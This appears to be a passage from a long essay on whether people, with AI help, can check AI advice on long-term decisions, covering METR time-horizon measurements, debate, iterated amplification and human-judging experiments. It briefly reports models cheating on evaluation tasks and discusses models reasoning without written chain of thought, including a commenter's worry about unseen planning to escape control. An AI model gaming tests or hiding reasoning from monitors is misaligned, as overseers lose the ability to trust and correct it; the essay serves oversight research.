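To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

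The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had people complete only 5 of the 31 tasks in the suite that take eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. If experts guess 20 hours for a task that would take a person 10, a model that completes it gets credit for a task twice as long.

There were too few tasks even at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about the original suite, noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies also train on heavily, so a company could raise its model's score without making the model better at long tasks in general. METR's expansion of the suite helped, lowering the upper end of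 Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. Within months, though, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated".

Cheating makes the problem worse. METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of growth if task length doubles every four months. Christiano's worry about tampering applies here too, since METR has to detect cheating before it can decide how to count it.

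METR has since built a harder set of tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. The January suite's ceiling was therefore a limit of the tests, and there is no sign that AI progress stopped there.

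### What the horizon leaves out

The tasks behind the horizons in the table are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the measurements nearly useless for predicting AI's effect on the world. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. They do not involve other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake severely. Automatic scoring also leaves less room for value judgements. A person writing the city's water plan would have to negotiate with farmers, stay within a budget and decide how much risk of a shortage is acceptable.

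Witkin also criticises the sample of people METR timed as very small and biased. METR describes a different problem: these people had little context, like new employees or freelancers seeing a project for the first time. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam reports. On that estimate, a 16-hour task in METR's suite could take such a person as little as 1.6 hours.

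The curve doesn't compare AI's success rate with people's either. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, so the horizon doesn't show how many people fail at a 16-hour task. Premise 1 is that AI's lead over people shrinks on longer tasks. A falling success rate for AI would support that only if people's success rate fell more slowly, or if AI lost ground to them in some other way. RE-Bench, which compares people and AI given the same amount of time, is more direct evidence about the premise.

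Another gap is that none of METR's tasks, however long, resembles a decision whose consequences appear decades later. Even a horizon of a thousand hours on this suite would not show whether a model is good at choosing between a desalination plant and a pipeline.

The November tests come somewhat closer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are fuzzy tasks, and the results suggest that AI's skill at precisely specified work does not fully carry over to them. But METR researchers scored the designs by their own judgement, without using them for years to see which proved valuable, so the tests don't establish whether the weakness extends to predicting distant consequences.

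### Other domains and real work

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR also estimated horizons outside its own suite, covering school-level and scientific questions, programming contests, the use of graphical software, driving and video.

| Domain | 50% horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
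| Using software by sight | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving cars (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 0.6 doublings a year |

Models could also correctly answer questions about roughly hour-long videos more than half the time, but METR doubts that a task horizon is an appropriate measure for this work, because finding one moment in a long video isn't necessarily a long task.

If the horizon for using software by sight doubles every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times puts it about two years behind programming, even though both kinds of work have clear tests of success. The horizon for driving doubled only about every twenty months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it did not study strategic judgement, so these figures can't be used to estimate a horizon for the water plan.

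Even within software, work that passes a test may not be usable. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic score. Its *Progress Report* also links to a finding that many AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, would not be merged into the projects' main code. A change can fix the tested fault and still be hard to maintain or break the project's conventions.

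Data from inside AI companies show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human time required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate varied widely with the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

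The curve worked out above for Mythos Preview predicts 84% success on three-hour tasks and 73% on six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents did much worse, even though most of a year of progress separates the first model from the October results. The researchers' familiarity with the work may explain much of the gap. If a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours would take one of METR's contractors thirty, the same curve predicts only 35% success, which is less than OpenAI observed.

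Naam thinks familiarity cannot explain the whole gap, particularly at higher reliability. He calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes for real work at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Even after a tenfold correction for familiarity, they would still be three to four times as long. His comparison depends on extrapolating beyond METR's ceiling and on companies' estimates of how long their own tasks take.

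He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts he examines had predicted. The OpenAI figures show fast growth at lower success rates. In October, the agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks more often than they had completed two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate in that range had more than doubled in seven months. These findings could both be true if agents are improving quickly at difficult work but still fail at many small tasks for mundane reasons, such as a missing instruction. That kind of improvement would be less useful to an overseer who needs dependable answers.

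The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to avoid the pass-or-fail format with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below this budget the AI is cheaper, and above it the person is. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It calculated from interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to speed up training by 1%.

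The six models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. The speedrun is more open-ended than most of METR's tasks because nobody specifies which idea to try, and people still did better with larger budgets. But timing a training run shows within minutes whether an idea worked, so feedback is fast here too. METR also stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

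### How much a model can do without written reasoning

Most recent models write out a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps in their reasoning, before they answer. People can read it to check how the model reached its conclusion or whether it considered cheating. Separate estimates cover the length of task a model can complete when it has to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. These come closer to measuring how much thinking a model can do where nobody can read it.

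*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) applies the method of an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, to an OpenAI model released in September 2026. The researchers instructed Astra to begin its response with the answer and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning text. They tested it on 37 benchmarks, including maths problems, logic puzzles and exercises in spotting sabotage by other AIs. Their rough estimate of its 50% horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

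These estimates also have a ceiling problem, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and there were too few long tasks for it to fail. On the 31 benchmarks that require only a short answer, the fitted curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. A commenter objected that this assumption needs evidence. The researchers replied that a model that fails at many short sudoku puzzles would surely fail at very long tasks without written reasoning, but acknowledged that the method was not very principled.

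The estimates for individual benchmarks are even less conclusive. Sixteen benchmarks had horizons precise enough to use, ranging from about 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a test of detecting sabotage. The median was two to three minutes, which does not exceed GPT-5.5's overall estimate, but it excludes the benchmarks that Astra had mastered. The raw scores are firmer evidence of improvement. Astra answered 77% of competition maths problems correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and solved 92% of the abstract puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI-1, compared with 28%. The gain on sudoku was smaller, from 25% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for Astra.

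These results bear on premise 3 of the argument about human judgement, that people with AI help reliably check the pieces. An adviser's explanation is more useful for checking if it is the reasoning that produced the advice. As a model becomes able to reach a conclusion without writing anything down, its written explanation can more easily leave out part of its reasoning. One commenter on the Astra estimates thought that even four minutes of unseen planning would be enough for a system to consider escaping human control. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitoring, but found the trend extremely concerning.

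Without written reasoning, Astra is reliable only on much shorter tasks than its 50% horizon suggests. Its estimated 80% horizon is only about a minute and a half, based on the curve fitted with the imaginary benchmarks included. If these figures are roughly right, a model still has to write down much of its reasoning to do long work dependably, which gives a person or another AI a chance to read it.

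## Splitting a large question into pieces a person can check

A council that cannot judge a thirty-year water plan as a whole may still be able to judge parts of it, such as whether the planners read the rainfall records correctly. This idea is premise 2 of the argument, and its main support is research on factored cognition, iterated amplification and debate. Researchers designed amplification and debate to train AI on work that people cannot grade, whereas the council would use them to make a single decision.

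### Factored cognition

*Factored cognition* means dividing a hard question among many workers, each of whom sees only one small, mostly independent piece. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page by a non-profit that studied the idea, explains it with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but works so fast that its answer comes back at once. Each copy can then have 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

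One layer of assistants adds 25 hours of work. Two layers add about 2,500 hours, and three add about 250,000, or 125 years of full-time work. Nobody in the tree works for more than fifteen minutes, so each contribution is short enough for someone else to check. A worker who is asked only how much electricity a desalination plant uses also has little chance to slant the answer in favour of building one.

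It is an open question which tasks would stay out of reach however large the tree became. Someone who has never studied physics can't learn a field theory in fifteen minutes, and it is unclear whether any number of such sessions could replace years of study. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a course on AI safety, gives a 1999 chess match as a reason for doubt. Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs who chose their moves together, with advice from strong players. The comparison is loose, because the amateurs could all see the whole board and did not divide the problem into pieces.

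### Iterated amplification

Nobody could afford to run a tree of a million tasks for every question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training an AI to give the tree's answer directly. Their method, *iterated amplification*, repeats four steps:

1. A person splits a question into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
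3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The AI trains to produce the same final answer from the original question alone.

At first the AI answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help, and the AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the AI to answer slightly harder questions, which it learns to answer next. The AI has something to learn as long as a person working with several copies of it does better than one copy alone. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

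Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. In one, each of 64 items points to another, and the AI has to work out where a chain of up to 63 jumps ends. A question about 40 jumps splits into two questions about 20, the second starting where the first ended. The AI learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while the AI trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of solved examples.

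A program split the questions in these experiments, and the paper acknowledges that they provide no evidence on whether people can split interesting real-world questions. Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers from the level below.

For real questions, Christiano and colleagues rely on an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. They expect AI copies to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies have no competing interests and can work one after another. The evidence from human groups is mixed. *The Task Space* reports an experiment in which 1,231 people worked on 20 varied tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task and its complexity, the groups did from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. Some of the bad results may come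 from problems that AI copies would avoid, but results this varied make it risky to assume that coordination helps with strategy because it helps with other tasks.

Amplification also trains the AI to match the answer a person would give with help, which may differ from the truth. If the person and the AI both overestimate how fast cities grow, nothing in the training would correct the error.

### Debate and the single path

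In *debate*, two AIs compete to convince a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the rules in *AI safety via debate*. Each AI states an answer, and then the two take turns making short statements. The judge picks as the winner the AI that gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to establish where that is true.

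The full case for an answer is often far too large for the judge to read. If every claim rests on *b* further claims, and this continues for *d* levels, the argument forms a tree with *b* to the power *d* claims at the bottom. A debate follows only one branch at each level, so the judge sees a path of *d* steps.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose an AI called Alice states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). She must also state how many are in each half of that range, and the judge confirms that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 40 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

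Here *b* is 2 and *d* is 40. The judge does 40 additions and one test, whereas a direct count would take about a trillion tests. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob has no false figure to pursue, so he loses.

The path is informative only because Bob knows where to look. If Alice had miscounted by a single number and Bob chose halves at random, he would have about a one in a trillion chance of ending at that number. Debate therefore moves most of the work from the judge to the opposing AI, and the judge has to rely on that AI being able and motivated to find the mistake.

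### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues used a known result from computer science to show how much this method can help a judge. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve only relatively easy problems. If one AI proposes solutions, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. If two AIs debate perfectly, and the number of turns may also grow polynomially, the judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE.

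PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomically long time. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no polynomial-time program can solve some of these problems. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of moves is limited. Nobody could search through all the possible games, but two perfect players can answer the question by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

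The judge may not have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a form of debate they call cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a long calculation. The other, Bob, either accepts them all or points to one that doesn't follow from the steps it depends on. For a calculation with *s* simple yes-or-no steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits: log₂ *s* to find the step Bob means, one for its result and two for its inputs. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

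This proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives conditions under which the honest side can win with limited computing time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where tiny errors in the pieces do not change the answer. That work is part of an effort to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that even the honest debater cannot locate.

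These theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but developers still have to find a way for AIs to learn it. For this reason, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any theory of scalable oversight.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a program as the judge. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels, while the debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% with pixels from a debate. Part of the gain came from the judge having to choose between only the two digits the debaters had named. When it could pick any of the ten digits and the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one, its accuracy was 74%. Trials with human judges and written arguments are a harder test of the method.

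### When checking is easier than solving

These methods help only if the pieces are easier to check than to solve. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person might try dozens of divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is correct. A claim that a city has no cheaper source of water is harder to confirm, because someone would have to check every possible source, although finding one cheaper source would refute it. In a debate, the opposing AI looks for a cheaper source, and if it finds none, the judge has some evidence for the claim.

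Checking a forecast of the city's population in 2050 may be no easier than making one. A checker can confirm the census figures and the arithmetic, but would have to make a better forecast to know whether this one is right. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the debaters can reveal evidence they cannot fake. They compare debate without such evidence to arguing over whether a coin landed heads when nobody ever reveals the coin. A council that has to sign a contract this year has the same problem, because it cannot observe the demand for water in 2050 before it signs.

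The judge must also be able to evaluate each step without understanding the whole argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to whether one line follows from three others, and the judge may be able to decide this even if some of the words are unfamiliar. Irving and colleagues ask whether people would be good at judging such steps, or whether a debater could slip in one that only looks logical.

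Some errors can't be seen in any single step. Suppose each year has a 20% chance of drought, and an AI presents a thirty-year simulation in which fifteen years are dry. Each dry year is plausible by itself, but the chance of at least fifteen is only about one in 4,000. Irving and colleagues identified this weakness in the basic form of debate, which can check a simulation step by step only if the simulation involves no randomness. The opposing AI could sometimes point to an average that looks wrong, but the researchers doubt that such a sign always exists.

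### The desalination plant in twelve pieces

Christiano and colleagues sketched how to split a similar decision, choosing between two designs for a public transit system. They divided it into usefulness, cost and risks, then divided these further, for example into construction costs, maintenance and disruption to the city. They chose the example partly because it takes ten years to get new evidence on how such systems turn out.

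The council could split its decision about the desalination plant in much the same way.

| Piece | Can people check it now? | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall trend so far | Yes, from records | AI analyses the records; a hydrologist repeats part of the analysis |
| Leakage from existing pipes | Yes, from meters | AI estimates the losses; engineers test a sample of pipes |
| Electricity used per cubic metre | Yes, at similar plants | AI collects figures; an engineer compares them with meter readings |
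| Cost per cubic metre, given the other figures | Yes, by arithmetic | AI calculates; an accountant recalculates |
| Construction cost | Partly, from bids and similar projects | AI finds similar projects; staff judge how similar they are |
| Cost of alternatives | Partly, for the options on the list | AI lists and prices options; staff look for omissions |
| Harm to sea life from the plant's salty waste | Partly, from surveys near other plants | AI summarises the surveys; a biologist visits the site |
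| Rainfall until 2064 | No, it is a forecast | AI runs climate models; the council chooses the range to plan for |
| Demand for water in 2050 | No, it is a forecast | AI projects demand; planners examine the assumptions |
| Price of electricity over the plant's life | No, it is a forecast | AI prepares scenarios; energy specialists challenge them |
| Political durability, or whether later councils keep paying | No, it is a forecast | AI finds precedents; councillors judge local politics |
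| Acceptable risk of a shortage | No, it is a value judgement | AI summarises residents' views; the council decides |

People can fully check four of the pieces and partly check three. Four depend on forecasts, and one is a matter of values.

Some pieces can also be split further than others. If an AI bases its demand forecast on population growth of 1.5% a year, the opposing AI might point out that growth over the last decade was 0.8%. After 25 years, the city would have grown by 45% at the higher rate but only 22% at the lower one. The judge can check the past growth rate against the census. But whether growth will speed up again is still a forecast, and further debate may not make it easier to check.

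Even the summary of residents' views needs checking. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out that people already find it hard to evaluate an AI's summary of 1,000 opinions, and that the summary may include opinions nobody expressed. It suggests splitting such work until a person can reliably oversee each part. Here, staff could sample claims from the summary and look for the residents who made them.

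*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a different way to divide the work, in which AI handles the pieces it is confident about and people handle the rest. An AI with well-founded confidence would probably pass the four forecasts to the council. This would help only if people are better at those forecasts than the AI, and splitting the question does not make them so.

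### How errors add up

Suppose people judge each of the twelve pieces correctly 95% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the recommendation is right only if all twelve judgements are. The chance that the recommendation is right is then 0.95¹², or 54%. To raise that to 95%, people would have to judge each piece correctly 99.6% of the time.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it catches 80% of the errors and never overturns a correct judgement, the error rate for each piece falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all twelve are right rises to 0.99¹², or 89%. If the second checker relies on the same AI as the first and catches only 40% of the errors, that chance is 69%.

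*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a person reviewing one model's answer, which is closer to the council's situation than a debate between two models. In its protocol, acceptance depends only on whether the answer passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim, so the person can ignore how persuasive the model is. This works for the electricity meter, but nobody knows how often a review would pass a false thirty-year forecast.

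The 95% figure is also too optimistic for some pieces. Suppose people are right 99% of the time about the seven pieces they can at least partly check and 70% of the time about the four forecasts. If we count the value judgement as right because it is the council's to make, the chance that every piece is right is 22%. Checking the seven more thoroughly would raise this to 24% at most.

But a recommendation can be right even if some of the pieces are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant can supply 100,000 cubic metres a day and costs $400 million, which the city repays over thirty years at 5% interest. At full capacity, the repayments come to $0.71 per cubic metre. Electricity adds $0.35 (3.5 kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each) and other running costs $0.30, for a total of $1.36. The city could instead buy water from another region for $1.60 per cubic metre and pay only for what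 it uses.

The plant is cheaper if it runs at more than three quarters of its capacity. Below that, the city spreads the repayments over too little water. The council therefore only needs to forecast whether growth and drought will keep the plant above that level, which is easier than forecasting the exact demand in 2050.

The price of electricity works the same way. If the imported water takes 1.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre to pump and its price rises with the cost of that electricity, electricity would have to average more than 22 cents before the plant, at full capacity, cost more than importing water. A council that treated the two costs as separate would put the limit at 17 cents.

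### What stays with the person

Christiano and colleagues have the person choose the pieces because there is no outside measure of a good answer, so what counts as good depends on how the person splits the question and combines the results. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) would instead have a highly capable AI split the question and combine the results, while judges of human-level ability check the pieces.

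Mai and colleagues illustrate the risk with an AI that books a restaurant for a group. It can ask each guest what they like, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. Each piece is fine on its own, but if the AI books a table at every restaurant anyone likes before it looks for one that suits them all, the group ends up with unwanted reservations. Mai and colleagues also warn that making the pieces simpler makes them harder to combine. The council could split its question into a thousand easily checked facts and be no closer to knowing whether to build the plant.

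The person also has to weigh the pieces. Irving and colleagues expect debate to handle this perfectly when the pieces combine in a simple way such as addition, as the costs per cubic metre do, but they are unsure about other cases. A cheaper supply and damage to a fishing ground, for example, can't simply be added together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that existing methods cannot combine pieces that are uncertain and depend on one another, such as rainfall, demand and the price of electricity.

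Finally, someone has to notice any consideration the pieces leave out. The table above has no entry for whether rising seas could flood the site, and checking the twelve pieces would not reveal the omission. Debate has an advantage because the opposing AI can win by naming the missing consideration. Amplification needs about ten levels of questions to find the best of 1,000 options by comparing them in pairs. A debate may need only two statements, in which one AI names its best option and the other names a better one. But two copies of the same model may overlook the same thing, and the judge still has to recognise that an omission matters.

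The council could delegate more of this work as AI improves. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated AI might eventually suggest useful subquestions and help weigh the answers. But the council split the question to avoid depending on an AI's judgement of the whole, and the more it relies on AI for these jobs, the more its decision depends on that judgement.

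## What experiments show about people judging with AI help

Debate and amplification work only if people can judge a small piece correctly with AI help. To test this, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, so nearly all the trials use questions that take minutes or, at most, hours to answer. The results help test premise 3, that people with AI help reliably check the pieces. They provide little evidence about premise 4, that people can choose the right pieces and combine the answers well, because participants usually receive a ready-made question and never have to weigh its answer against others.

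### Early trials

Before AI models could serve as useful assistants, Ought ran experiments on factored cognition and on evaluating answers piece by piece, with people standing in for the models. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on whole books. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. A person could judge a summary at any level by comparing it with the text one level below. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* counts this as an early success on a realistic task. However, a book can be split by going through it in order, while a council's water question does not come already divided into parts.

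*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an Anthropic experiment in which people answered questions while chatting with an unreliable AI model. Some were exam questions from many subjects, and others were about a long text that participants had little time to read. People with the chatbot did substantially better than the model alone or people alone.

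Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have done best by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it doesn't require them to notice when the model is wrong. The lower accuracy could also be because people had longer conversations about harder questions.

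The debate studies of 2023 and 2024 compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer. They often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and in this set-up debate did better than consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that making debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy, while a stronger consultant reduced it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges instead of people, and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly when there was no hidden text.

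### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent debate trials, with 507 human participants and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

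Some participants each chose between two statements, read one short debate and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser instead. The researchers also tried several ways of combining people's judgements.

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then a related question | 51% | 58% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43% | 63% |
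| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The gains for single judges and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the gain on related questions was not. Discussing a debate in small groups after reading it brought no further gain, and accuracy stayed at about 62–63%.

A single judge's 58% is not very good, since guessing would give 50%. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, for which the 95% interval is roughly 47% to 68%. The group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen towards 50% if some members had just guessed again. The trial is therefore better evidence that debate can weaken a false belief than that it reliably leads people to the truth.

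People's confidence was a useful guide to which judgements to trust. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But only 28% of judgements met that threshold, so a council that acted only on judgements like these would have no answer to most of its questions.

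The same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right more often than the human judges, but the researchers had not given these AI judges false beliefs to start with.

The single adviser in this trial had to argue for an answer the researchers assigned, which was wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. A council would normally ask an AI for its own best answer, which is right more often. To be worth using, debate has to produce better judgements than that approach does.

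### Checking an answer that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues used this stronger alternative. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on three quarters of the questions. They chose questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, so that participants would know little about the subjects.

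In the first experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions each, before and after talking to the AI. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This did not improve their overall accuracy, although a follow-up analysis found that it helped on the questions the AI had got wrong.

The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together useful information from its replies, or both. In another 20, the AI supported the correct answer during the conversation. People would find fewer contradictions in a system that makes consistent errors or tries to deceive them.

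The second experiment allowed much more thorough checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw an answer from GPT-4. Half also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to check its answer. These smaller questions are checkable pieces in the sense of premise 2. For example, the list for checking a Lojban translation of "I could do nothing but cry" included questions about the exact meanings of the words *klaku* and *krixa*.

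The list did not help. People who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Anyone who accepted every AI answer without research would have scored 75%.

Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the failure may have had more to do with which pieces the AI chose than with people's ability to check them. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might choose better.

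More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A councillor could make the same mistake by confirming the AI's claim about the desalination plant's electricity use and becoming more convinced that the city should build it.

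An adviser that is usually right is also hard to improve on. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of an AI's correct answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, this loses 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the checker has to correct more than 30% of the AI's errors to do better than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the loss is 9.5 points, and correcting every error would recover only 5.

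### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

One way around this problem is to give people only the cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker and human raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the human majority vote was right 80.6%.

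On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, though, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human majority's verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This fits a review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, which found that teams of people and AI typically did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

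Jain and colleagues then gave people various parts of the AI's work on the least certain sentences. The AI had split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. People's accuracy improved significantly only when they saw the search results and quoted passages without the reasoning or the verdict. This raised the average rater's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

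When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well as the evidence, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 79% for people who saw only the evidence and 71% for people with no help. But on sentences the AI had misjudged, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than people with no help, which is a direct measure of over-reliance. People who saw only the evidence did no worse on those sentences than people with no help. Showing people two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, possibly because people ignored them.

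A majority vote of people who had seen the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, more experienced raters scored 82.7% without help, compared with 75.1% in the first round, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the least certain sentences. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. Assistance that works in a first trial may therefore stop working, or start to reduce accuracy, as its users improve.

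These results also show that it was optimistic to imagine a second checker who catches 80% of errors and never overturns a correct judgement. On the least certain sentences, people with the evidence disagreed with about 21% of the AI's correct verdicts and caught 64% of its errors. They still did better than the AI on these sentences because it was wrong so often. If the same rates had applied to every sentence, overall accuracy would have fallen from 87.7% to about 77%.

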